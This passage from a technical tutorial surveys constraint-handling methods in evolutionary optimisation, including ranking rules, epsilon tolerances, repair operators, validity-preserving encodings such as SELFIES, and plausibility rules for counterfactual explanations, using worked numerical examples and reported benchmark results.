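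The rules never use the fitness of an infeasible candidate, so they work even when that fitness does not exist, as with the graphics programs that cannot run. When a population has no feasible candidates, selection depends only on how much each candidate violates the constraints. Venkatraman and Yen (2005), in *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, make this a separate first phase, in which the objective is not used until the search finds a feasible solution.

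An older method by Powell and Skolnick also ranked every feasible candidate ahead of every infeasible one, but compared infeasible candidates by a combination of fitness and violation. Michalewicz found that this method often got stuck at an infeasible solution when the feasible set was small. Deb's third rule ignores fitness when comparing infeasible candidates, but a search can still get stuck where every small change increases the violation.

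The ranking rules need no penalty factor, but the units of the constraints still matter because the third rule compares total violations. Useful infeasible candidates survive mainly when feasible ones are scarce. In the machine example, a candidate in the gap loses to every feasible candidate, just as it does with r = 10. If the search finds a feasible candidate and always keeps the best one, the final answer will be feasible. Otherwise, the search returns the candidate with the smallest violation, so the user still has to check that the violation is zero.

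### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao proposed stochastic ranking in 2000 to give promising infeasible candidates a better chance. The method sorts the population by repeatedly going down the list and comparing neighbours. If both are feasible, the one with the higher fitness moves ahead. If at least one is infeasible, the method compares them by fitness with probability P and by violation otherwise. The sorting ends when a pass changes nothing or after a fixed number of passes.

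With P = 0 the ranking follows Deb's rules, and with P = 1 it ignores the constraints. Users normally choose a value slightly below 0.5. At P = 0.45, the impossible 24-year-old moves ahead of the feasible 60-year-old in 45 per cent of their comparisons. An infeasible candidate with lower fitness than a feasible neighbour ranks below it regardless of the draw.

The advantage over a penalty is that the user doesn't have to decide how many points of fitness a year of violation is worth, because P has the same meaning in any units. Infeasible candidates with high fitness can survive throughout the run, including those in the gap between two feasible regions. An infeasible candidate may therefore rank first at the end, so the user has to save the best feasible candidate separately.

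### The epsilon-constrained method

Another way to relax Deb's rules is to treat any violation up to a tolerance ε as zero. With ε = 10, every speed in the machine example counts as feasible, and the population can cross the gap and gather at 57. When ε falls below 3, 57 becomes infeasible again, and the smallest violations are now on the side next to 60.

The tolerance has to reach zero before the end of the search, or the winner will violate the constraint by as much as the remaining tolerance allows. In the worked example, a final tolerance of two years would make (70, 20, 46) the winner, though it is two years short of feasible. The main choice is therefore how fast to reduce ε.

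Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RDEx-CMOP*, start with the largest violation in the first population and use the formula

ε = ε₀ × (1 − t)^c,

where t is the fraction of the budget used so far. They choose c so that ε is about 0.0025 halfway through the run. If the worst starting profile were 58 years short, the tolerance would be 12.6 years after a tenth of the run and less than one year after a quarter. Since the profiles use whole years, the remaining three-quarters of the run would be equivalent to Deb's rules.

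*RDEx-CSOP* sets the tolerance, ε, from the current population instead. Initially, ε admits the 80 per cent of candidates with the smallest violations. This share falls to 20 per cent halfway through the budget and about 3 per cent after four-fifths of it, when ε drops to zero. The schedule adjusts to the size of the violations, but the total violation still depends on how the user weights the constraints. The final answer has the same guarantee as under Deb's rules if the search finds a truly feasible candidate and keeps it after ε reaches zero.

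### Violation as a further objective

The user can also treat the violation as a second quantity to minimise. One candidate then dominates another if it is at least as good in both fitness and violation, and better in at least one. The search keeps candidates that no other candidate dominates. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes use dominance to choose parents, without a penalty function, in *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*.

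The drawback is that most undominated candidates can be infeasible. The worked example has one undominated profile for each violation from 0 to 58 years. Only one of these 59 is feasible, and the 18-year-old with 50 years of work is among the other 58. A search that ranks them all equally would spend most of its effort on infeasible profiles. If the second objective were the number of broken constraints, only two undominated profiles would remain, the feasible 70-year-old and the 18-year-old, with no intermediate profiles to guide the search from one to the other.

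This approach needs no penalty factor, and infeasible candidates survive as long as no other candidate dominates them. But the user has to decide how to divide effort between the objectives and pick out a feasible answer at the end. The search may end without one, as shown by the earlier experiment with software configurations, which counted broken constraints as one of five objectives.

A single violation total can also hide which constraint is causing the problem. In *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) create a separate small population for each constraint that blocks the main population. Their method had the best overall performance of nine algorithms on 87 test problems and 28 engineering problems. All of these problems had several objectives, so the result may not carry over to a search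 with a single fitness score.

### How the methods compare in tests

*GNBG-C* (Ghasemzadeh, Babakhani and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods: Deb's rules, an adaptive epsilon method and a static penalty with a factor of one million. All three used the same search algorithm, differential evolution, which creates candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. The test set had eight groups of 15 ten-variable problems, and each method had 30 runs per problem with 10,000 evaluations per run.

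In four of the groups, every run with these methods found a feasible candidate within 2,500 evaluations. The table covers the other four. The gap is the average difference between the best feasible result and the known optimum at the end of the run.

| Problem group | Feasible share of search space | Runs feasible after 2,500 evaluations, out of 450 (Deb / epsilon / penalty) | Final gap (Deb / epsilon / penalty) |
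|---|---|---|---|
| Small feasible region | 0.60% | 450 / 449 / 450 | 66.6 / 57.2 / 66.5 |
| Optimum on five constraint boundaries | 0.27% | 450 / 422 / 449 | 63.7 / 61.3 / 62.5 |
| Most variables in every constraint | 0.16% | 444 / 447 / 449 | 61.3 / 51.9 / 60.4 |
| Constraints on very different scales | 1.86% | 393 / 382 / 398 | 65.8 / 60.8 / 64.4 |

All but three of the 10,800 runs across the eight groups had found a feasible candidate by the end. Deb's rules and the huge penalty produced nearly the same gaps throughout, as expected if both make almost any infeasible candidate lose. The epsilon method had the smallest gap of the three in every group, although it was sometimes slower to find a feasible candidate.

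The last two rows suggest how much the scale of the constraints matters. Both groups had 12 constraints that involved most of the variables. The last group had more than ten times as much feasible space, yet more runs were still without a feasible candidate after 2,500 evaluations. Its constraints had coefficients from 0.0001 to 10,000, so a few of them could dominate the total violation. (Some also oscillated more rapidly, which may have contributed.)

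Stochastic ranking had the smallest final gap of all eight algorithms in every group, ranging from 17.5 to 40.3. However, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues ran it on a different search algorithm, so the ranking method may not be the only reason for the smaller gaps. A genetic algorithm with Deb's rules found a feasible candidate in 3,585 of 3,600 runs.

In these tests, the problem generator places the constraints around the best point of the original objective, so that point is always feasible and no infeasible candidate can score better. The results therefore measure how well the methods find and search a feasible region. They don't measure how well the methods resist an impossible candidate with a higher score, which is the central difficulty with such candidates.

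The 2025 competition at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation used 28 other problems, with 30 variables, 25 runs per problem and 600,000 evaluations per run. According to the results in *RDEx-CSOP*, all four algorithms compared failed to reach a feasible solution in any run on the same four problems. The winner, which used the epsilon method, had an average final violation of less than a billionth on each of the other 24. Many evaluations and a good ranking rule therefore do not guarantee a feasible solution. If a search fails this way, the user may not be able to tell whether it missed the feasible region or none exists.

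### When a model predicts the constraint

When nobody can write the constraint as a formula, the user can train a model to predict which candidates are feasible. Garate-Perez, López de Calle-Etxabe and Ferreiro (2025) did this in *Data-Driven Differential Evolution in Tire Industry Extrusion* for a machine that presses rubber into strips for tyres. They wanted settings that would bring the strip to a steady, correct shape as quickly as possible after each start.

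The data covered 5,821 past starts. In 33 per cent the strip became steady, in 7 per cent it never did, and in 60 per cent the operators cut it off before it reached the measuring device. A random forest learned to predict these three outcomes from the settings. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 on test data. A second model, trained only on successful starts, predicted how long the strip would take to become steady.

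The search minimised the predicted time. The penalty multiplied this time by 135 if the first model predicted an unsteady strip, and by 1,280 if it predicted that operators would cut the strip. Such factors prevent the search from selecting nearly any setting that the model classifies as infeasible, but they do not penalise an infeasible setting that the model classifies as feasible.

By a rough calculation, if the model correctly classified 87 per cent of feasible settings and the same share of infeasible ones, nearly a quarter of the settings it accepted would be infeasible, because infeasible settings are twice as common as feasible ones. The search then chooses the accepted setting with the shortest predicted time. The model that predicts times was trained without any failures, so its prediction for a setting that would fail could be far too short.

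The opposite mistake, calling a feasible setting infeasible, only means the user may miss an improvement. The worked example has the same asymmetry. If a model learns the age rule with 4 in place of 6, the winner is (70, 20, 46) however large the penalty, which is two years short of the true rule. If the model learns 8 instead, the winner is (70, 20, 42), which is feasible and only two points below the best feasible score.

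Garate-Perez and colleagues also required the settings to be physically consistent, noting that the strip cannot become steady before the machine's screws reach their target speed. But their constraint allows the screws' start-up time to be up to 50 per cent longer than the predicted time for the strip to become steady. The best setting for one product had a predicted time of 4.1 seconds, so the constraint would have accepted it even if the screws needed 6.1 seconds to reach speed.

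For the three products, the search reduced the predicted time from 24.8, 29.3 and 36.8 seconds with typical settings to 9.9, 4.1 and 7.0 seconds. The paper estimates an average reduction of 65 per cent, but the team had not tested the new settings on the machine and acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for prediction errors. The time model's ranking was only moderately accurate, with a Kendall correlation of 0.41, or about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order. A user could lower the risk by accepting only settings that the first model rates as very likely to succeed, then testing the best few on the machine before relying on any.

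## Repair operators and operators that keep every candidate valid

Penalties and ranking rules put infeasible candidates at a disadvantage in selection, but the search still spends time creating and scoring them. A repair operator changes an infeasible candidate into a feasible one. A validity-preserving operator turns feasible candidates only into other feasible candidates, so the results need no repair.

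### Choosing what to change

To repair a candidate, the program finds the constraints that the candidate breaks, chooses which values to change, changes them until the constraints hold, and scores the result. The choice of which values to change matters most. The child (24, 10, 40) from the earlier crossover is 32 years too young for its history. Raising its age to 56 gives a feasible profile with a fitness of 32, while cutting its work to 8 years gives one with a fitness of 16. Cutting schooling alone can't make the profile feasible, because 40 years of work require an age of at least 46 even without any schooling.

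Both repairs change the profile by 32 years, so preferring smaller changes would not help choose between them. Coello Coello notes that there is no standard way to design a repair. It can be greedy, making the best available change at each step, or random, and its success depends mainly on how well the user can find a good procedure.

A greedy repair of the profiles would give up as little fitness as possible for each missing year. It would raise the age first (losing half a point per year), then cut work (one point) and finally schooling (two points). Given the impossible 18-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 50 of work, it raises the age to the limit of 70 and cuts work to 44 years, which already gives the best feasible profile. A repair that cuts work first and then schooling turns the same candidate into an 18-year-old with 12 years of schooling and no work, whose fitness is 15.

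The greedy repair does so well here because the best feasible profile has no unused years. Only about 3 per cent of all feasible profiles have none, but the share rises to about 46 per cent in a random starting population if the program repairs every infeasible member greedily. This helps if the best candidates lie at the limit, but otherwise it draws much of the population away from them. Coello Coello warns that such a bias can harm the search.

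*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, which repairs solutions proposed by a language model, gives a formal definition. According to *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026), a repair R must always return a feasible candidate, leave feasible candidates unchanged, and keep the size of the change in proportion to the violation:

d(R(x), x) ≤ α × v(x).

Here d is a measure of distance between candidates and α is a constant. If distance is measured in years, both repairs of the 24-year-old meet this condition with α = 1. A crude repair that replaced every infeasible profile with the best feasible one would also meet it, but only with α = 103, because it could change a profile by 103 years to correct a breach of one year. When α is small, the candidate keeps more of what it inherited.

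### Keeping the original or the repaired version

The program can write the repaired candidate into the population or use it only to score the original. If it writes the 56-year-old back, later generations inherit the higher age. If it uses the repair only for scoring, the population still contains (24, 10, 40), but with a fitness of 32 instead of 48. Every profile with that history and an age from 18 to 56 then has the same score, so selection no longer favours the impossible younger ages. Using the repair only for scoring preserves variety in the population, but the user must report the repaired version of the winner.

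Coello Coello reports that Liepins and colleagues never wrote repaired candidates back into the population, while Nakano always did. Orvosh and Davis had the best results on combinatorial problems, such as routes and schedules, when they wrote back 5 per cent of the repaired candidates. Michalewicz found 15 per cent best for numerical problems with nonlinear constraints. Both percentages are rules of thumb from particular sets of problems, so a user would do well to test several.

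### When repair is difficult

Some repairs can fail. *Exposure-Length Trade-off Optimization for Obstacle-Aware Intrusion Paths in Heterogeneous Wireless Sensor Networks* (2026) evolves paths that an intruder could take around obstacles in an area monitored by sensors. Each path is a list of points joined by straight lines. The repair goes through the points in order and moves each invalid one by a random amount, increasing the maximum distance in stages up to the full height of the area. It makes at most 100 attempts at the last stage. If these fail, or if the finished path still crosses an obstacle, the program discards the path without scoring it.

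The order of repairs can also affect the result. *SpecAHD* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) starts with a feasible set of routes and improves it one region at a time, keeping each change only if a checker accepts the complete solution. Every step therefore leaves a feasible solution, though the proof assumes that the checker recognises the feasible set exactly. Each accepted change alters the starting point for the next one, so a different order may lead to a different solution.

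A program may repair breaches of some constraints and penalise breaches of others. *Chance-Constrained Bi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization for the Open-Pit Mining Operational Planning Problem* (2026) describes a program that plans the work of shovels and trucks in a mine. To repair a plan, the program first corrects the shovel assignments, then removes trips to places where no digging is planned, and finally adjusts the remaining trips to the available ore, loading capacity and truck time. Some other constraints only have to hold with a certain probability, and the program adds breaches of these to a penalty instead of repairing them.

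For some problems, nobody knows an efficient repair that always succeeds. One example is airline crew scheduling, which Chu and Beasley (1998) discuss in *Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms*. The airline chooses from a list of round trips so that every flight has exactly one crew. Adding a round trip to cover one flight may give another flight two crews, and removing the surplus trip may leave other flights with none. Chu and Beasley therefore allowed infeasible schedules and gave each one separate scores for cost and constraint violation.

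### SATIBEA: repair with a logic solver

Software product lines have thousands of linked features, which makes it hard to write a repair by hand. Henard and colleagues therefore combined the evolutionary algorithm IBEA with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for on/off values that satisfy a list of logical rules. They called the combination SATIBEA. Its "smart mutation" repairs an invalid configuration as follows:

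1. Find all the broken constraints and the features they mention.
2. Release those features, so that each can be on or off, and keep the settings of all the others.
3. Ask the solver to complete the configuration.

One configuration of the nine-feature graphics editor has colour rendering and rectangular selection but lacks the required colour palette. The broken rule involves colour rendering and the palette, so the operator releases both. Black-and-white rendering stays off, and the editor must have one kind of rendering, so the solver has to turn on colour rendering and the palette, which makes the configuration valid.

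Releasing only the features in broken rules is not always enough. Suppose crossover combines the first seven features of a colour editor that has only selection by colour with the last two of the black-and-white editor. The child has a palette and black-and-white rendering, which exclude each other. The operator releases these two features but keeps selection by colour, which requires the palette. It also keeps colour rendering off, which requires black-and-white rendering. No valid completion exists, so a program needs a fallback, such as releasing more features.

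SATIBEA also has a "smart replacement" operator, which replaces a random member of the population with a new valid configuration from the solver. With its normal settings, the solver returns nearly the same configuration every time. Consecutive Linux configurations had an average difference of 0.0004, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Henard and colleagues raised this to 0.59 by randomly changing the order of the constraints, the order of the features within them, and whether the solver tried "on" or "off" first.

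SATIBEA uses ordinary mutation with a probability of 98 per cent and each of its two smart operators with a probability of 1 per cent. Invalid configurations can therefore remain in the population for some time, but the program records every valid configuration it finds and chooses the final results from that record.

### How much the solver and the evolution contribute

Henard and colleagues tested SATIBEA on the five operating systems on which random sampling had found no valid configuration. They compared it with plain IBEA, which started with one valid configuration, and with a control that took varied configurations from the solver and used no evolution. Each method had 30 runs of 30 minutes per system. The table gives the median hypervolume, a measure of how well the valid configurations found meet all the objectives together (higher is better):

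| System | Features | Constraints per feature | Plain IBEA | Solver without evolution | SATIBEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6,888 | 49.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.113 | 0.162 |
| uClinux | 1,850 | 1.3 | 0.196 | 0.130 | 0.303 |
| Fiasco | 1,638 | 3.2 | 0.024 | 0.288 | 0.289 |
| FreeBSD | 1,396 | 44.5 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.249 |
| eCos | 1,244 | 2.5 | 0.040 | 0.259 | 0.288 |

The solver accounts for much of SATIBEA's improvement over plain IBEA. On Linux, the control, which used the solver without evolution, reached about 70 per cent of SATIBEA's hypervolume, and on Fiasco it did almost as well as SATIBEA. It did worse than plain IBEA only on uClinux, which has the fewest constraints per feature. Evolution still helped, as SATIBEA was significantly better than the control in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered three quality measures on five systems. The other two comparisons, both on Fiasco, were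 close to ties.

SATIBEA did not need to start from a valid configuration, and on Linux it made most of its progress in the first 15 minutes. However, the features' costs, defects and records of previous use were random numbers. In a real product line, these values may depend on each other in ways that make evolution more or less useful.

Later researchers looked for repairs that change fewer features. A satisfiability solver stops at any valid completion, whereas integer programming can look for the best one by a numerical measure, such as the number of features changed. *Reparation in evolutionary algorithms for multi-objective feature selection* (Saber, Brevet and colleagues, 2021) replaced SATIBEA's solver with a form of integer programming. The new repair changed fewer features and took less time, and the search produced better results on average, especially for the largest feature models.

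Integer programming can also require a lot of computing resources. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) uses it to repair plans for blocking parts of a computer network. The repair always produces a feasible plan, but it needs a great deal of memory, and the resources it needs in the worst case grow very quickly with the size of the network. Before the repair, the program randomly unblocks some of the blocked points, but not those that mutation or crossover has just changed. This makes the repair less likely to undo those changes, and the technique is useful more generally.

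### Encodings that build in the rule

A suitable encoding can make repair unnecessary. In the worked example, the user can store schooling S, work W and idle years G, none of them negative, and calculate the age:

A = 6 + S + W + G.

No combination of S, W and G can then describe someone too young for their history. The graduate becomes (16, 2, 0) and the older worker becomes (10, 40, 4). One-point crossover after the first value gives (16, 40, 4), a 66-year-old, and (10, 2, 0), an 18-year-old. Crossover after the second value gives a 28-year-old and a 56-year-old. All four children are feasible, but with the original encoding, each cut produced an impossible child.

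The fitness function becomes

f = 1.5S + 0.5W − 0.5G − 3.

Mutation also becomes more useful. A single mutation that gives the graduate four more years of schooling now also adds four years of age, so the fitness rises from 22 to 28 without breaking the rule.

The user still has to enforce the age limits of 18 and 70. Without them, the best profile is a 76-year-old with 20 years of schooling, 50 of work and no idle years. Its fitness of 52 is higher than that of the best feasible profile, but such a person could exist and fails only the age limit. If G can be anything from 0 to 64, about 46 per cent of the combinations meet the age limits, whereas 56 per cent of profiles were feasible in the original encoding. A better encoding therefore does not necessarily leave fewer candidates to reject, but here they are rejected only for their age.

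Tours through a set of cities need a different approach. Suppose the parents are ABCEFD and CABDEF. Ordinary crossover after the second city gives ABBDEF, which visits B twice and never reaches C. A permutation crossover keeps AB from the first parent and adds the missing cities in the order they appear in the second, which gives ABCDEF. This method always produces a complete tour.

A valid child may still lose what made its parents good. A tour's length depends on which cities it links, and ABCDEF contains two links, C to D and F back to A, that neither parent had. Edge recombination, a crossover operator from 1989, builds the child from the parents' links where possible. It could produce ABCFED, a new tour in which every link comes from at least one parent.

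### An encoding for molecules

Chemists often describe molecules with strings called SMILES, in which letters stand for atoms and pairs of numbers mark where rings close. A random change can leave a ring open or put a fluorine atom, which can form only one bond, in the middle of a chain. *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) introduced an encoding in which every string of symbols describes a molecule that obeys the bonding rules. In the paper's nine examples, with one, two or three mutations each, all the mutated SMILES strings were invalid and all the mutated SELFIES strings were valid.

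SELFIES keeps every candidate valid by making the meaning of a symbol depend on which bonds are still available. For example, a string might specify a fluorine atom, two carbon atoms that each have a double bond to the previous atom, and a nitrogen atom with a triple bond. Fluorine can form only one bond, so the first carbon gets a single bond instead. The second carbon gets its double bond, which leaves it with two free bonds, so the nitrogen gets a double bond instead of a triple one. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) compares the encoding to a very simple programming language, in which running the string creates the molecule.

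When every candidate is valid, genetic algorithms can use simple operators. *Augmenting Genetic Algorithms with Deep Neural Networks for Exploring the Chemical Space* (2019) mutates molecules by inserting or replacing random symbols, and occasionally adds a common ring of carbon atoms. *Optimized Drug Design using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms with SELFIES* (2024) also uses ordinary one-point crossover.

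Because each symbol's meaning depends on earlier ones, a change near the start of the string can alter much of the molecule. Coello Coello describes a similar problem with an encoding that maps numerical candidates into the feasible set. If the set has several separate parts, a small change in the code may produce a very different candidate, which makes it harder for children to inherit their parents' strengths.

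Obeying the bonding rules also does not make a molecule stable or useful. The encoding would accept many of the strange nitrogen-rich molecules that got undeservedly high scores from the models described earlier. *Optimized Drug Design using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms with SELFIES* removes unwanted compounds from its starting data and checks at the end whether the results are new and have the desired properties.

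### Operators for numerical constraints

Operators can also preserve validity without a new encoding. Michalewicz describes a method for linear constraints, such as the age rule, that starts with feasible candidates. Before mutating a value, the program calculates which new values the constraints allow, given the rest of the candidate, and picks one. For the 24-year-old graduate, it could change the age to anything from 24 to 70, the schooling to anything up to 16 years, or the work to anything up to two years.

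For crossover, the method takes a weighted average of the parents:

aX + (1 − a)Y, with a between 0 and 1.

With a = 0.5, the graduate and the older worker have the child (42, 13, 21), whose history requires an age of only 40. Linear constraints make the feasible set convex, so such an average is always feasible. (In the example, the program would also have to round to whole years without breaking the rule.)

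Averaging fails for the machine with dangerous speeds between 40 and 60, because 35 and 65 are both safe but their average, 50, is not. As with rejection, mutation can improve the graduate's profile only by first making it worse.

### Changing several features together

For product lines, a validity-preserving operator has to change several features at once. *We're Not Gonna Break It! Consistency-Preserving Operators for Efficient Product Line Configuration* (Horcas, Strüber and colleagues, 2022) generates such operators automatically from the feature model. For each feature that can be on or off, one operator turns it on and another turns it off, and each also makes all the other changes that the rules require. In a program for mobile phones, for example, turning on photo transfer by SMS also turns on sending photos, receiving photos and copying media. Turning off one of three screen sizes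 turns on one of the other two.

They criticise repair during the search because it takes time and because it is not linked to the change that broke the rule, so it may undo a useful change or push the search in an arbitrary direction.

The graphics editor illustrates the second problem. Suppose mutation adds a palette to the black-and-white editor, which breaks the rule that a palette and black-and-white rendering exclude each other. SATIBEA's smart mutation releases both features but keeps colour rendering off. The only valid completion removes the palette again, so the repair undoes the mutation. A consistency-preserving operator that turns on the palette would also switch rendering from black-and-white to colour.

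Smart mutation can make the same move if the search turns on colour rendering first. That breaks two rules, so the operator releases all three features, and the solver can return either the old editor or the new one. Whether repair undoes a mutation can therefore depend on which feature changed first.

The method records which operators produced each configuration so that it can recombine two of them. A child starts as a copy of one parent, and the method then applies the operators that appear only in the other parent's history. Every step produces a valid configuration.

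### Results and preparation costs

Horcas and colleagues put these operators into a tool called aCaPulCO and compared it with SATIBEA and MODAGAME, whose repair randomly switches features until the configuration is valid. All three tools used IBEA, and each had 30 runs of 5,000 evaluations per feature model. The table gives the median hypervolume and the time needed to generate aCaPulCO's operators:

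| Feature model | Features | Preparation time | aCaPulCO | SATIBEA | MODAGAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wget | 17 | 0.2 s | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Tank War | 37 | 0.4 s | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Mobile Media | 43 | 0.4 s | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| WeaFQAs | 179 | 131 s | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| BusyBox | 854 | 1.5 s | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EMB ToolKit | 1,179 | 10 min | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| CDL ea2468 | 1,408 | 20 s | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
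| Linux Distribution | 1,580 | 43 s | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Linux 2.6 | 6,353 | 10 min | 0.33 | 0.29 | none |
| Automotive 2.1 | 14,009 | 10 min | 0.30 | 0.02 | none |

Random repair worked well for the three smallest models but found no valid configuration for the two largest. On the automotive model, only 3 per cent of the configurations that SATIBEA returned were valid. aCaPulCO never returned an invalid one, and it searched faster than SATIBEA on nine of the ten models.

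These search times exclude preparation. On Linux 2.6, SATIBEA's search took about 1.9 seconds, so ten minutes would have allowed about 300 such searches. SATIBEA also uses its smart mutation only about 1 per cent of the time, or roughly 50 times in 5,000 evaluations. Horcas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20,000 evaluations, and aCaPulCO still had the best results. But they did not give SATIBEA the same total time as aCaPulCO, so it is unclear from this test which tool is better for a single search.

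Preparing the operators in advance is easier to justify when the search will be repeated, because they depend on the rules and not on the costs or benefits of the features. A company that has to reconfigure its software whenever costs change can generate the operators once and reuse them.

The team limited the tool to ten minutes, and it ran out of time on three models. Linux 2.6 has 6,302 features besides the core ones that every product must include, which suggests about 12,600 operators, but the tool had generated only 3,844. It also kept just one version of each operator, even where the rules allowed several sets of accompanying changes. The search still did well, which suggests that it can benefit from an incomplete set of operators.

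The operators handle only the basic structure of the feature model and simple rules, such as "this feature requires that one" or "these two exclude each other". Horcas and colleagues removed more complex rules from the models before the test, so some configurations that counted as valid might break the rules of the real product. Another method can translate complex rules into simple ones, but the translated version of Linux 2.6 was too large for the tool. Horcas and colleagues suggest using the operators to preserve the simple rules and SATIBEA's solver to repair any breaches of the complex ones.

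### Choosing between repair and prevention

Repair has an advantage if the search needs to be able to reach every feasible candidate. A proper repair leaves feasible candidates unchanged, so it does not block any that ordinary mutation and crossover could produce. Standard mutation can in principle turn any configuration into any other, although the chance of making many correct changes at once may be tiny.

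An operator that keeps every candidate valid does not necessarily let the search reach every valid configuration. For example, one that turns a single feature on or off at a time could never leave the black-and-white editor. Changing features in groups solves the problem in this case, but Horcas and colleagues have proved only that their operators produce valid configurations. They expect that a complete set of operators could reach all of them, but the limits on generation time and on the versions of each operator may make some unreachable.

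Both approaches introduce bias. Repair favours the candidates that its procedure tends to produce, such as profiles with no idle years. An encoding or a set of operators makes some changes easy and others difficult. A user could detect this bias by running the search with fitness switched off, so that every candidate has an equal chance of reproducing, and checking which feasible candidates appear too often or not at all.

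Repair adds work during each search. It is convenient if candidates rarely break the rules, a simple procedure can correct them, or the user needs only one search. Special operators take work to prepare beforehand, so they make more sense if ordinary operators would produce mostly invalid children and the same rules will apply to many searches. A simple encoding, such as the one with idle years, takes almost no extra work, so it is worth looking for one before adding a solver.

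Whichever method the user chooses, someone has to state the rules correctly. If an encoding set the school starting age at 4 instead of 6, it would produce the same infeasible winner as a model that learned the rule with that error, and the program would report no violation. A repair operator would also leave the 20-metre lens unchanged, because the lens broke no stated constraint.

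## Plausibility rules for profiles of people

Rules are hard to state correctly when the candidates describe people, because real lives have many exceptions. Mistakes also matter more, because a bad result can mislead the person it describes. Both problems arise with counterfactual explanations, which show a change to a person's data that would have led a model to give the desired decision. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that its model would have approved her loan if she had earned 5,000 more a year.

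Without plausibility rules, the search for a profile can produce useless advice. In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) ran a genetic algorithm on Adult, a set of US census records often used to test models. One record described an unmarried 33-year-old Black woman, and the model predicted that she earned less than $50,000. To raise the prediction, the algorithm's top suggestion was a profile of a married white 38-year-old who was still female but had the family role of husband.

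### Plausible and reachable profiles

Schleich, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, state the search as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

minimise d(x, x′)

subject to M(x′) > 0.5, x′ in P, and x′ in R(x).

Here x is the applicant's profile, x′ is the changed profile and d is the distance between them. The model M scores each profile between 0 and 1 and approves those that score above 0.5. P is the set of plausible profiles, which describe someone who could exist. R(x) is the set of reachable profiles, which this applicant could come to have starting from x.

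Plausibility rules are the same for everyone, so the user can prepare them in advance. A plausible profile may still be unreachable, depending on where the applicant starts. For example, a 22-year-old with a master's degree is plausible, but a 40-year-old applicant can't become 22.

Papers define these words differently, so a reported plausibility rate means little without its definition. Schleich and colleagues call a reachable profile "feasible", although that word has a broader meaning in optimisation. Asemota and Hooker count the rule that nobody gets younger as part of plausibility, and call a profile "achievable" if the particular person could attain it. A change of career may be plausible in their sense but not achievable for someone who has family duties or lacks the right qualifications, and the data may not record these obstacles. In *P2CE*, Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026)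 call a profile plausible if it is probable given the data.

This search looks for the closest profile that passes the threshold, whereas most searches described so far look for the highest possible score. Its results are therefore less likely to have extreme values. But the model, like a surrogate, also scores impossible profiles, so the closest profile above the threshold can easily be one that no person could have.

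### How GeCo applies its rules

GeCo is a genetic algorithm that enforces such rules. The user supplies a database of past cases and two kinds of statement. A GROUP statement limits a set of features to combinations of values that occur in the database. If education and income form a group, the search can't pair a level of education with an income that nobody in the database has at that level. A PLAF statement (short for plausibility and feasibility) sets a condition. In the paper's example, gender cannot change, age can only increase, and anyone who gains a higher level of education must also age by more than four years.

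With the default settings, the search works as follows:

1. Start with the applicant's own profile and create up to 20 variants for each group of features, changing only that group. The values come from the database, and common values are more likely.
2. Score all the candidates and keep the best 100.
3. Mutate each of these by changing one more group that still has its original value, with up to five variants per group.
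4. For crossover, take the best candidate for each set of changed features and combine the changes of every two of them. If both changed the same group, choose one version at random.
5. Check the rules after every mutation and crossover, and change further features where a rule requires it. This is a form of repair.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model approves all of the best five candidates and none of them is new.

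A lower score is better. The score is

d(x, x′) if the model approves the profile, and

d(x, x′) + 1 + (1 − M(x′)) if it does not.

The distance never exceeds 1, so every approved profile ranks above every refused one. This ordering resembles Deb's rules, with approval in place of feasibility. The search tries single changes before combinations because applicants can act on a few changes more easily than on many.

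CERTIFAI, an earlier genetic algorithm for the same task, starts from a population of approved profiles and moves them closer to the applicant. Schleich and colleagues report that GeCo found closer profiles in much less time, but they compared it with their own version of CERTIFAI because the original code was not public.

### One applicant, step by step

The paper's example applicant is a 22-year-old woman with education level 3 and an income of 80,000. To follow her through the search, suppose that the lender uses this invented model, with income in thousands:

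M = 0.08 × education + income/400 + (age − 22)/200.

Her result is 0.44, which the model classifies as a refusal. Suppose also that the database contains three relevant pairs of education and income: level 3 with 80,000, level 3 with 90,000, and level 4 with 90,000. The distance is the average change across the four features, with each change divided by that feature's range. The ranges are 50 years for age, five steps for education and 200,000 for income. Gender stays the same.

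| Age | Education | Income | How it arises | Model's output | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3 | 90,000 | mutation | 0.465 | 0.013 | 1.548 |
| 30 | 3 | 80,000 | mutation | 0.480 | 0.040 | 1.560 |
| 27 | 4 | 90,000 | mutation and repair | 0.570 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 30 | 3 | 90,000 | crossover of the first two | 0.505 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The third profile began as a 22-year-old with education level 4. The model would have approved that profile too, and such a person may well exist. But this applicant can't gain a higher qualification without getting older, so the program replaced her age with one above 26.

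Neither of the first two changes is enough for approval on its own, but crossover combines them into the profile with the best score. The resulting advice, to earn 10,000 more and apply again in eight years, satisfies every rule but is little help to someone who needs a loan now.

The definition of distance also affects the advice. GeCo lets the user give weight to the number of changed features. If that number counts for half of the distance, the best profile changes only the woman's age, to 35, so the advice is to wait 13 years.

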